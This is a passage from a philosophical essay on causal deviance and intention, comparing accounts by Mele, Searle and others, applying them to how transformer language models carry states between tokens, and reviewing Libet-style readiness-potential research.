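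Robyn is not guiding her hand. It would not follow Kim if Kim moved along the sill, and it would have shaken at the same speed if Robyn had planned a slower wave. One could reply that Mele means more by sustaining than keeping something going, since he speaks of intentions *motivationally* sustaining actions, and Robyn's fear is not her motivation to wave. This reply excludes the tremor, but only by requiring the intention to sustain the movement in the right way, and the theory was supposed to explain what the right way is.

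Mele and Paul Moser give guidance a central place in "Intentional Action" (1994). Di Nucci quotes their analysis in full. Slightly simplified, it holds that a person does something intentionally if and only if:

1. she does it, and her doing it is an action;
2. she suitably follows a plan contained in one of her intentions, so that the plan suitably guides her;
3. either the process by which she does it is close to what her evidence indicates, or her doing it displays a suitably reliable skill;
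4. the route she follows is a reliable means to the result, and this depends in the right way on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The first condition excludes the climber, because loosening his grip is not an action, but this presupposes the notion of action. The second excludes Robyn's tremor. The third and fourth mainly exclude lucky successes that occur beyond the agent's body, such as the stampeding pigs. The original wording uses "suitably" five times, which leaves much to the reader's judgement.

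Di Nucci argues that guidance by a plan does not solve the problem of deviance. A gunman who intends to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest has a different intention from one who simply intends to shoot her dead, so adding the plan changes the example. A critic can also construct a new deviant case to fit the new plan. The bullet might hit the victim's chest and fail to penetrate her bulletproof vest, but knock her onto a knife that kills her. A defender who keeps adding detail will end up with plans that nobody could have in mind. Di Nucci thinks the same argument defeats any attempt to specify the climber's plan so that it excludes his loss of grip.

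This is a good objection to making plans longer. It is less damaging to guidance, because guidance is a relation between the plan and the movement, and a theorist can require it without adding anything to the plan. Robyn's plan can be as simple as waving her hand at the cat. Di Nucci allows that some strategies may not change the agent's intention. He thinks control is missing, but Mele and Moser's fourth condition already mentions control, so the disagreement is mainly about whether mental causes can explain control.

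Markus Schlosser excludes the tremor in another way. He holds that the intention must cause the movement in virtue of its content, and that nervousness breaks this connection because it has no content. The second claim seems too quick, since Robyn is nervous *about* waving at her cat. But her nervousness does not transmit the details of her plan to her hand, which may be enough for Schlosser's argument.

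Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that ordinary actions also have parts that do not respond to any content. A person who kicks a ball makes many small leg movements that she never represents. Schlosser could say that these movements are not intentional, but Di Nucci observes that the kicker would hardly deny having meant to do whatever kicking the ball required. We can avoid this dispute by requiring only that the plan shape the features of the movement that it specifies, since the motor system can supply the rest.

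Shepherd prefers to ask how easily the agent could repeat the success. His example is Frankie, a poor batter who shuts his eyes, swings in a spasm and happens to hit a home run. If the ball had come in an inch higher or slightly faster, he would probably have missed. Shepherd measures control by the agent's rate of success across many such variations. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 varied throws, and comes within an inch of it in 46, has modest control over hitting the bullseye and rather more over getting close.

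On this view, an intention causes behaviour non-deviantly when the agent's degree of success is normal for her across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances, and comes about through the causal pathways that normally produce her successes. Robyn's tremor fails the second condition because she does not normally wave by trembling.

But someone whose hand trembled at about the right speed every time she intended to wave might pass both tests, although she would be as helpless as Robyn. Shepherd holds the agent's intention fixed and varies the circumstances. To show that she is helpless, we also have to vary the intention and see that her hand trembles just as fast when she means to wave slowly.

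### Faults inside the motor system

An intention might also meet all of Mele's conditions at the start, and something could still go wrong later. Some causal theorists hope to solve this problem with motor representations, which Pacherie also used to repair Searle's account. Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, argues that motor representations do not solve it.

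Intentions seem to have contents that one can state in a sentence, but motor representations do not, so it is unclear how an intention could select the right motor representation. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia named this the interface problem. They propose that an intention can point to a motor representation, much as a person can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie, who distinguishes a separate level of motor intentions, propose special action concepts that trigger stored patterns of movement. Shepherd thinks that some proximal intentions have both kinds of content, and Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani think that intentions and motor representations share a single format.

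Shepherd cites an experiment in which Day and colleagues (2016) asked people to move a cursor to a target while giving them false visual feedback about the position of their hand. Before each movement, the participants reported where they were aiming. Their movements gradually drifted to compensate for the false feedback, which indicated that their motor systems were adapting implicitly. This adaptation was weaker when they aimed further from where they had usually reported aiming. People's intentions therefore seem to have influenced how their motor systems adapted. Chen accepts that the result shows a close connection between the two but points out that this connection could exist without intentions having a double content.

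Chen then grants that one of the four theories may be right and asks whether it would rule out deviance. John intends to go down on one knee to propose. The stress gives him cramps, which lower him to his knee so smoothly that he notices nothing, and his motor representation of kneeling is normal. In another case, Jun is about to swing a golf club when anxiety makes his muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual swing. Both men have the right intention and motor representation, and the right movement occurs, but neither moves intentionally.

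A third case is less successful. Jane intends to raise her hand, and a spasm raises it first. Chen says that her intention caused her arm to rise, but the spasm comes from a neurological condition unrelated to her intention, so the case is a coincidence rather than a deviant causal chain.

The cases of John and Jun show that having an accurate motor representation at the time of the movement is not enough. A causal theorist can reply that the motor representation must also *produce* the movement. By Chen's own account, the cramps lowered John to his knee, so his motor representation did not. Chen also considers a version in which the cramps cause the motor representation, which then controls the movement. If this happened every time, the cramps might be part of how John kneels. Chen compares this case to that of an old painter with Parkinson's disease whose hand stops shaking whenever he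 concentrates. The painter surely paints intentionally, even though his control depends on an unusual effect of his concentration.

The harder case for Mele involves two errors that cancel out. Suppose the philosopher means to sweep his hand to the left. His intention directly triggers motor commands, but a momentary error makes them commands for a sweep to the right. A second error, in the nerves of his arm, reverses the direction, and his hand goes left into the glass. The intention was the proximate cause of the commands, and the commands produced a movement that matched the plan, but his hand went in the intended direction only by luck.

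If his nervous system reversed directions twice in every movement, he would have an odd but good way of moving his arm, and his hand would move to the right whenever he meant it to. The two faults are a problem because they happened to coincide on one occasion. So the proximate-cause condition needs guidance as well, even for movements that nervousness doesn't affect.

### Brand's and Thalberg's versions

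Other philosophers had proposed both direct initiation and sustaining before Mele. Di Nucci names Myles Brand and Irving Thalberg, both writing in 1984, among those who hold that psychological states guide and sustain action. Brand's immediate intention is close to Mele's proximal intention, since it concerns acting now, directly causes the movement and continues to guide it. Thalberg emphasised continuing causation more than initiation, and argued that deviance is not a real problem for an analysis of intentional action. Robyn's tremor suggests that he was too optimistic, at least if an intention sustains whatever would stop without it.

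According to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Thalberg took his inspiration for this part of the causal account from Frankfurt, a critic of causal theories. The paper also asks whether the intention that starts a movement is the same one involved in carrying it out. If so, the theorist has to explain what makes it a single state while the agent keeps adjusting to new information; otherwise, the theorist has to explain how several intentions work together. Mele thinks it is the same intention, since he holds that the persistence of the initiating intention sustains the action. That seems right for Robyn before her nerves take over, because she can follow Kim along the sill with her hand while her intention to wave at the cat stays the same.

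### What Searle and Mele require

Searle's and Mele's accounts treat many cases alike. Both exclude the climber who panics before he begins to let go, and both need something like sensitivity to the intention's content to exclude the one who panics afterwards. Barry combines elements of the two. He reports the common view that intentions refer to themselves, and he argues that in deviant cases events conflict with this content, so the intention does not guide the behaviour. Mele doubts that intentions refer to themselves, so he cannot explain guidance this way, but he also avoids the worry about infants that Searle faces.

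Searle requires that:

- an intention-in-action cause the bodily movement;
- the content of this intention include the requirement that this very intention cause the movement;
- the content keep having its effect, as that content, until the movement occurs;
- the sequence of events be reasonably regular and go roughly as planned.

Mele requires that:

- the agent have a proximal intention, and so be settled on carrying out a plan now;
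- this intention directly set off the motor commands;
- the intention persist and sustain the movement, if the movement lasts long enough;
- the plan guide the movement.

They differ on three points:

- Self-reference: Searle puts the causal requirement into the intention's content. Mele treats it as a fact about how the intention has to work.
- Phenomenology: Searle introduces intentions-in-action partly through the experience of acting, and on some readings that experience is the intention. Mele defines proximal intentions by their plans and functions, without mentioning any experience.
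- Proximate causation: Searle allows any number of steps between the intention-in-action and the movement, so long as the content stays effective throughout. Mele allows nothing like nervousness between the proximal intention and the motor commands, and relies on guidance for what happens after that.

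## What a transformer carries from one token to the next

Searle and Mele both require an intention to persist throughout a movement. When a language model writes a line of verse, anything that sustains the line has to last from one forward pass to the next, or the network has to produce it again each time. Which of these happens depends partly on the transformer, the design most language models use.

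### One token through the network

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a couplet written by Anthropic's model Claude. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Suppose Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, is writing the same second line and has just produced "hunger". For simplicity, I treat each word as one token.

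The program looks up the embedding for "hunger", a stored list of 4,096 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. Each of 32 layers then adds to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. By the upper layers, the total reflects the context as well as the word, including perhaps the fact that a rhyme is due.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. From the current token's numbers it computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin liken the query to a question about the preceding text, and the key to an index entry for the information at a given position. The value is the information itself. The layer compares the current query, *q*, with the key *k* of every token so far, including the current one, and converts the scores into weights:

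weight on token *j* = softmax(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, with higher scores getting larger weights. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If "it" at the end of the first line has most of the weight, most of what "hunger" receives will come from there. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The second part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms the current token's numbers without using any other token.

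After layer 32, the network converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling procedure picks "was". On the next pass, only "was" goes through the layers, because the key-value cache already holds the keys and values for "His" and "hunger" from every layer. This pass adds the keys and values for "was" to the cache and leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

### The loop through the chosen token

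Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below. If layer 20 computes something at "hunger", layer 21 can retrieve it at "was", "like" and every later token, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. Fan, Lavril and colleagues identify this as a basic limitation of the design in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). A stored result remains available, but each revision of it sits at least one layer higher, so a chain of revisions in Llama 3 8B can have at most 32 steps. Information can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through the chosen token, whose embedding enters the first layer on the next pass.

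Fan and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on small models. In one task, the model had to track an agent's position on a grid through 100 moves and turns. A standard transformer was right 68 per cent of the time, while a modified version, in which every layer could draw on earlier results from all layers, was right every time. In another task, the models had to follow short programs with three variables. The standard transformer scored 33.7 per cent and the modified version 99.1 per cent. Doubling the standard model's layers from four to eight raised its score only to 47.4 per cent. Today's large models have many more layers and can also write down intermediate results, so the limit restricts them less than it did these small models.

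Because of this limit, a transformer can keep an aim more easily than it can repeatedly revise one without writing anything down. If the line is to end in "rabbit", the network can compute this once and leave it in the cache. The length of line remaining changes with every word, but each pass can work that out from the text. Robyn's intention to wave could likewise stay the same while her hand followed the cat. The limit therefore still allows guidance, and mainly affects cases in which the target itself has to change many times and none of the changes appear in the text.

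### Bytes in the cache and bits in a token

The cache can hold far more than a token conveys. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, lists 32 attention heads for the 4,096 numbers, which makes 128 numbers per head, and a format that takes two bytes per number. Each token therefore adds:

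2 × 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The first factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. The total is just over a million bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, so the cache entry is roughly 62,000 times as large.

The 17 bits in this ratio apply only if all the tokens were equally likely. A token with probability *p* conveys −log₂ *p* bits, which is about 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 6.6 bits for a probability of 0.01. The million bits are only a storage capacity. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes a similar comparison but counts only the bits per number that remain reliable despite noise.

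The text and the weights (the network's learned settings) determine everything in the cache, so the only new information the loop adds at each step is the choice of token. The million bits measure how much later passes can reuse without recomputing it, and the 17 bits measure how much can get from the top of the network back to the bottom.

An unlikely choice therefore adds the most information. Suppose that after "His hunger was like a starving", the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and "wolf" 0.01, and the sampler draws "wolf". The next pass starts from the ordinary embedding of "wolf", which carries no sign that the word was unlikely. But the cache still holds much of what the network computed when "rabbit" was likely, so the upper layers could in principle detect the mismatch. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden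 states also retain information about correct continuations that a model does not produce. The model might still save the rhyme by continuing "wolf with a carrot habit". It is a separate question whether a system whose words depend on such draws can be settled on anything.

### Four places for a sustaining state

A state that sustains a line could be in the text, in the cache, in the weights, or in something the network computes afresh on each pass. One way to tell these apart is to imagine changing each one once, halfway through the line.

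| Where the state lies | From one pass to the next | How long a single change would last |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | Persists | For the rest of the text |
| Key-value cache | Persists until the program discards or rebuilds it | Until the program rebuilds the cache |
| Representation computed afresh | The network re-creates it | One pass, unless the change reaches the text or the cache |
| Weights | Standing disposition | Through this text and all later ones |

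The text includes any reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If it has written "end on rabbit", every later pass can use that note, but the note may still have no effect on the poem. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that when a person works out a proof on paper, what she writes at one step is a key part of the input to the next. They cite evidence that reasoning models don't always rely on their written steps in this way, since the validity of those steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Researchers can test whether a note affects the answer by editing the note and seeing whether the answer changes.

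Writing things down also takes more tokens than 17 bits per token would imply. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that a state of 110 bits could fit into seven tokens. But in its benchmark, the most compact natural-language wording that a model could reliably read took about 20 tokens per component of the state.

It is less clear whether a pass stores anything in the cache for the sake of later passes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possibilities. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs case, whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too.

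Ordinary training adjusts what the network does at one token partly to reduce its errors at later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models without this influence and measured how much worse they performed. On an artificial task that rewards early preparation, they did much worse. In one version, the error score rose from 0.003 to 1.03, where always answering zero would score 1.26. The difference was much smaller for small language models such as GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching, but pre-caching became noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, a Google model, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features of immediate use did.

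Breadcrumbs might be enough to sustain an action. A stored state can keep a line heading for "rabbit" even if it is there only because it helped predict the word "His". Whether the state is a breadcrumb matters more for deciding whether to call it a plan than for explaining how the action is sustained.

The network could also work out the rhyme again on every pass instead of storing a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most of the open models they tested kept drawing on the last word of the first line in this way, while one, Gemma-3-27B, came to rely on information held at the line break. In the other models, the word to be rhymed persists, rather than the choice of a rhyme.

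The weights stay the same throughout but are not about any particular line. They dispose the model to complete rhymes, much as Mele's habit disposes him to unlock his office door in the morning. He has that habit even when he is asleep, but he intends to unlock the door only when he gets there. The weights explain why a model would form a state directed at "rabbit", but are not themselves such a state.

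### Rebuilding the cache

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that very little connects one forward pass with the next. As Beckmann and Butlin report his view, the only continuity is the transcript and the unchanged weights, which is too little for any lasting psychological subject. One could make a similar argument about sustaining an action. If the program can rebuild the cache from the text and the weights at any time, perhaps the cache is just a convenience and each pass starts from scratch.

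*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides technical support for the premise. The researchers had six small models each generate 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 without one by running the whole text through the network at every step. The program always chose the most probable token, and each model produced the same output both times. Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache only saves time.

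The keys and values have to be rebuilt carefully, however. Qasim and colleagues also tried recomputing them layer by layer from the residual stream, which worked for five of the six models. In the sixth, most layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the method did not reproduce how those layers handle positions. The model's score on a standard test fell from 49.2 per cent to 25, about what guessing would give.

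Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that even an ordinary rebuild is not exact. They gave three models mathematical word problems and let them write up to 128 tokens. With numbers stored in 16 bits, the texts produced with and without a cache differed in every case. The two methods add numbers in different orders, and because computers round the result of each addition, the totals can differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and the texts then diverge. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed. The longer outputs may partly explain why Chodavarapu and Xu found differences that Qasim and colleagues did not, though the studies also used different models and number formats.

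The cache may still sustain something even though the program can rebuild it almost exactly. The total in a calculator's memory follows from the keys someone has pressed, but the next result still depends on that total. Similarly, a pass that uses the cache receives only the newest token directly, so earlier words can influence it only through the cache. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar point about the amount of information involved. In the larger Llama 3 70B, a prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions (8 sets × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

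The text alone also doesn't determine what comes next. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a different model taking over after "His hunger". It receives the same words but has to build its own cache, and it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". If there was a state directed at "rabbit", it was part of the first model's processing and was not carried over to the second.

The argument does succeed against a stricter view, which requires a single physical state to last for the whole line. Apart from rounding differences, a model writes the same words with or without a cache. On the stricter view, whether anything sustained the line would therefore depend on a software setting that makes almost no difference to the line. This can happen in practice when a conversation moves to a new server, which usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether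 we should then speak of a new individual or of one individual whose states the system periodically reconstructs.

It seems more reasonable to count a re-created state as sustaining a line, provided it has the same content each time and the words depend on it. But a re-created state responds differently to interference than one that persists. Suppose someone changes the stored "rabbit" state to "habit" halfway through the line. With a cache, every later pass uses the changed state. Without one, the next pass restores "rabbit", unless the change has already affected a word in the text. Chodavarapu and Xu's rounding errors persist in the same way as the cached change, on a small scale, because the cache stores them and they go on affecting later steps. Replacing the residual stream with values from the uncached run typically removed less than 1 per cent of the difference.

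Re-creation is hard to fit with Searle's formula, which requires *this* particular intention to cause the movement. Pacherie's drinker, for example, forms the same intention at 10:00 and again at 10:05, but acts only on the second. If a network re-creates a state for every word, no single state causes the whole line. Searle could treat the series as one intention with interruptions, and Mele would have to say something similar about what it takes for a proximal intention to persist. They would have some reason to do so, because each state follows reliably from the same text and weights.

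### What counts as the movement

The token is the smallest unit of a model's output that could correspond to a bodily movement. A model does not produce a token by first producing something else, so producing a token resembles the basic actions in Mele's minimal plans. But producing a single token, like flicking a finger, leaves nothing for an intention to sustain.

Training rewards the network for predicting the next token, but this does not establish that each token needs its own intention. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this kind of training that predicting tokens is *all* a model does, an inference they call the redescription fallacy. People speak by moving their tongues and lips, and we do not usually look for a separate intention behind each movement.

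A state could help sustain the writing of a word that takes several tokens, but a line of verse takes longer. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, which gives the model time both to keep to a rhyme and to choose words that lead up to it.

The choice of unit also affects how a state compares with human intentions. If the movement is the word "rabbit", a state that forms at the line break is about something later, like a prior or distal intention. If the movement is the whole line ending in "rabbit", that state is present from the start and is more like an intention-in-action or a proximal intention. It seems best to choose the unit based on what the state represents. A state that represents only the final word is about that word, even if it affects the others. If it also represents how the line reaches that word, the line is the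 better unit.

Some models can also make tool calls. A tool call is text in a fixed format that another program reads and carries out, for example by running a search or deleting a file. The model writes the call over many tokens, and the call normally has no effect until it is complete. If the call is to delete a file, we can treat the finished call as the movement and the deletion as its effect. If a state representing the right file name disrupts the later passes, and they produce that name by luck, this is the counterpart of basic deviance. If the model writes the call as planned, but the call crashes the other program and the crash happens to delete the file, the case is like that of the stampeding pigs.

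### Designs that change the loop

Several designs in use or under study in 2025 and 2026 depart from the loop described so far. The smallest change is to train a model to predict several coming tokens at once. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this made models only modestly less short-sighted than ordinary training did. How far ahead the models' internal states carried information depended more on the task than on the training method. If a model also outputs several tokens per pass, the smallest unit of output becomes a group of tokens, but a sustaining state could lie in the same places as before.

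A larger change is to feed the network's internal results back to its lower layers without turning them into a token. In *Lapras* (2026), a model writes nothing while it reasons, and the program converts the vector from the last layer into the input for the next step. Looped transformers run text through the same layers repeatedly. Such designs loosen the limit that Fan and colleagues described. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares the roughly 15 bits in a token with the 40,960 bits in a vector of 2,560 numbers. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, using vectors in place of the text that a tool returns.

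A wider channel does not guarantee that a state will last. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to apply an operation repeatedly to a hidden state, then read out the result. When the state passed along only as a vector, accuracy beyond two steps was between 0.01 and 0.06. When the state was tied to discrete tokens, the best version read it out perfectly at every depth. *SCOPE* concludes that lasting states need this kind of anchor, which is a lot to infer from one type of task. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites work in which reasoning in vectors did better than written reasoning on problems that involve backtracking.

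Hidden loops also make rebuilding harder. The transcript does not record the intermediate steps, so a new server would have to rerun them in order instead of processing the whole text at once. If no step involves a random choice, the original text and the weights still determine the result.

Diffusion language models need not write from left to right. In the masked version, the program starts with a row of blanks, and the network fills them in over several rounds. "Rabbit" could appear at the end of the line in the first round, with the words before it still missing. The draft would then carry the aim from round to round in readable text, and the network could fit the earlier words to the ending already there.

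## Signals recorded before an action, in brains and in models

Searle and Mele both hold that an intention helps cause a movement while it is under way. If so, a recording of someone's brain just before she moves might pick up the intention, and a recording of a model's activations before it writes a word might pick up whatever corresponds to an intention in the model. Researchers have made both kinds of recording and found in both activity that predicts the act some time in advance, but it is much less clear what this activity contributes to the act.

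### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the electrical potential over the brain's motor areas shifts gradually before people move of their own accord. This shift, called the readiness potential, is too small to see in a single scalp recording, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average them. The average shows a slow ramp that can begin a second or more before the movement.

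In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues compared the start of this ramp with the moment when people become aware of wanting to move. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment in advance, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the arm detected the start of muscle activity.

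| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | about 550 ms |
| Participant reports first feeling the urge | about 200 ms |
| Muscle activity begins | 0 ms |

Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate such movements before the person is aware of deciding to move. *A Meta-Analysis of Libet-Style Experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) found broadly the same order of events across later studies. But its estimate of the interval between the brain signal and the reported urge was based on only six studies and was very uncertain. It is also unclear how accurately people can time their own urges.

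For a causal theorist, the important question is what begins 550 milliseconds before the movement. If it is a proximal intention, people have such intentions well before they notice them, and the intentions take more than half a second to move a wrist.

### Single neurons before the urge

In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded single neurons and small clusters, whereas a scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons. The participants were 12 patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. They did a version of Libet's task in which they waited for at least one turn of the clock hand and then pressed a key when they felt the urge. On average, they reported feeling the urge 193 milliseconds before the key press. Muscle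 activity began about 93 milliseconds before the press, roughly 100 milliseconds after the reported urge.

Fried and colleagues compared each unit's firing in the last 400 milliseconds before the urge with its firing about two seconds before it. In the medial frontal lobe, which includes the supplementary motor area, 128 of 760 units changed their firing rate, some increasing and others decreasing, and 55 units already differed from their baseline one second before the urge. In the temporal lobe, only 20 of 259 units changed, about as many as expected by chance. They could predict the decision on single trials with over 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported urge, from the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area.

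Every trial in the experiment ended with a key press, so the accuracy doesn't measure how often similar activity occurs without one. The recordings also don't show whether the neurons' activity is related to the upcoming urge or the upcoming key press. The time at which a neuron's firing changed had an average correlation of 0.48 with the time of the urge and 0.49 with the time of the key press, and the two events were too close together to separate.

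Some of this activity depends on which movement the person chooses. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, when the patients could choose which hand to use, firing rose more in neurons on the side of the brain opposite the hand they chose. The same review reports that electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation made that part move. This is better evidence of causation than a recording, because the experimenter produces the activity. But it shows only that this region can produce urges and movements. The early changes in firing could still have some other role.

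In a later review, Fried treats activity in frontal and parietal areas as the source of the experience of acting voluntarily. On that view, the early firing leads to the experience but need not be the intention itself.

### Mele's argument from reaction times

Mele, in *Effective Intentions* (2009), argues that the brain signal that begins about 550 milliseconds before the movement is probably not a proximal intention. Libet's participants had agreed to flex at some point in each trial, so they already had a general intention to flex. The signal might reflect an urge to flex soon, preparation for flexing, or part of a process that later produces a proximal intention. None of these requires the participant to be settled on flexing *now*, just as someone can want to retaliate for an insult without intending to.

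Mele uses reaction times to estimate when the proximal intention forms. In Haggard and Magno's (1999) experiment, participants watched a clock like Libet's and responded to a tone as quickly as they could. Muscle activity began an average of 231 milliseconds after the tone. A participant must detect the tone before acquiring an intention to respond to it now, so the step from proximal intention to muscle activity must take less than 231 milliseconds. If this step takes about as long in Libet's task, the participants there acquired their proximal intentions more than 300 milliseconds after the readiness potential began, close to when they reported the urge.

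Responding to a tone may not involve a new proximal intention. The participant has already decided to respond when the tone comes, and this conditional intention might let the tone trigger the movement directly. The 231 milliseconds would then not measure how long a proximal intention takes to produce a movement. Still, it would be strange if an unimpeded proximal intention to make a simple movement took over half a second to have any effect. Such a delay would also be hard to reconcile with Mele's requirement that a proximal intention trigger motor commands directly.

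Mele also cites a variant of the task in which Libet asked people to prepare to flex at a set time but not to flex. A readiness potential appeared on these trials too, although the participants knew all along that they would not flex. Preparation seems to be enough to produce the early signal.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* offers another defence of intentions. It accepts that unconscious processes precede intentional actions, but suggests that an intention may do something other than initiate the movement. The obvious candidates are sustaining and guiding the movement, which an intention could do even if it arrived late. This defence works better for a longer action, such as crossing a street, than for one as brief as flexing a wrist.

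### How a ramp can come from noise

Mele and Libet disagree about what the early signal is, but both assume it is a process that begins some time before the movement and leads up to it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) challenge this shared assumption in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*.

Their model belongs to a family that psychologists use for perceptual decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. As *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* points out, a person who moves at her own pace has no sensory evidence to accumulate. Schurger and colleagues therefore propose that agreeing to the task brings her motor system nearer to the threshold, and random fluctuations determine when it gets there. In each short step of time, the level of activity changes as follows:

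change in level = (drift − leak × level) × length of time step + random noise

The drift is a weak, steady push from the general demand to move at some point. The leak pulls the level back down, more strongly the higher it is. The movement starts when the level first reaches the threshold. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies this as a biased Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which also describes how random knocks move a particle around inside a bowl.

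Suppose, with invented values, that the drift is 0.1 per second, the leak is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the level would climb towards 0.2, where drift and leak balance, so the person would never move. With noise, the level varies around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations takes it to 0.3.

Suppose a researcher lines up many trials at the crossing and averages backwards from it. At the crossing, the level is 0.3 on every trial by definition. A tenth of a second earlier it was probably still close to 0.3, since the level changes gradually. Many seconds earlier it could have been anywhere around 0.2. If we ignore the requirement that the crossing be the first in its trial, the average is about 0.24 two seconds beforehand and 0.26 one second beforehand. These averages form a smooth ramp, although nothing in particular happened two seconds before the movement. Averaging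 a river's level over the days before each flood would give a similar curve, even if the river rises and falls all year.

Schurger and colleagues chose the drift, leak and threshold that best matched how long their participants waited before moving. With the same values, the model closely reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people, from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the movement (r² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is a fairly demanding test because they did not adjust the values to fit the brain data.

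They also tested a new prediction in 150 further trials. Participants did Libet's task as before, but sometimes a click told them to press the button at once. If activity fluctuates all the time, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the response will be fast. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third, at the same electrodes that showed the readiness potential. Participants could not have anticipated the click, so this difference is unlikely to reflect preparation for responding to it.

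In this model, the early fluctuations help cause the movement, because a higher level makes crossing the threshold more likely. But they are not *about* the movement in the way that an intention is, and most of them lead to no movement. The best candidate for acquiring a proximal intention is the crossing itself, which Schurger and colleagues call the "neural decision to move now". They place it about 150 milliseconds before the movement, late enough to fit Mele's estimate. Their participants reported the urge at nearly the same time, 152 milliseconds before the movement, but they treat the crossing and the conscious urge as different things and leave open whether the urge has any effect.

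The accumulator also changes how we should interpret other gradual averages. Fried and colleagues noticed that averaging across trials can make sudden changes look gradual when they happen at different times on different trials. When they examined single trials, they found that some neurons changed gradually and others abruptly.

### Evidence of preparation, and choices that matter

Pure noise is probably not the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could press a key to skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped when instructed. Their brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial as the key press approached, especially before self-chosen skips. The accumulator model could reproduce this result only if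 its noise decreased before a self-chosen action. Something more consistent than a chance fluctuation therefore seems to happen before these actions, although it may not amount to an intention.

*Probing for intentions* reports that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation. This finding is consistent with both the accumulator model and the older view that the signal marks unconscious preparation, so it does not show which is right.

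In all these experiments, people do something trivial, and when they do it doesn't matter. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared choices that had consequences with choices that didn't. Participants pressed a left or right key to choose between two charities. In the deliberate condition, the choice could bring $1,000 to the charity they preferred. In the arbitrary condition, both charities would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or greatly reduced before the deliberate ones.

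Participants pressed the key intentionally in both conditions. If every such press involves a proximal intention, the readiness potential cannot be the mark of one, because it would then have appeared in both. This is a useful addition to Mele's argument because it doesn't rely on comparing reaction times. But activity related to weighing up the charities might have masked a readiness potential in the average, which weakens the argument. The result also limits what the accumulator explains, since people's reasons for choosing one thing over another may bring activity to the threshold with less contribution from noise.

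### Reading a response from the prompt

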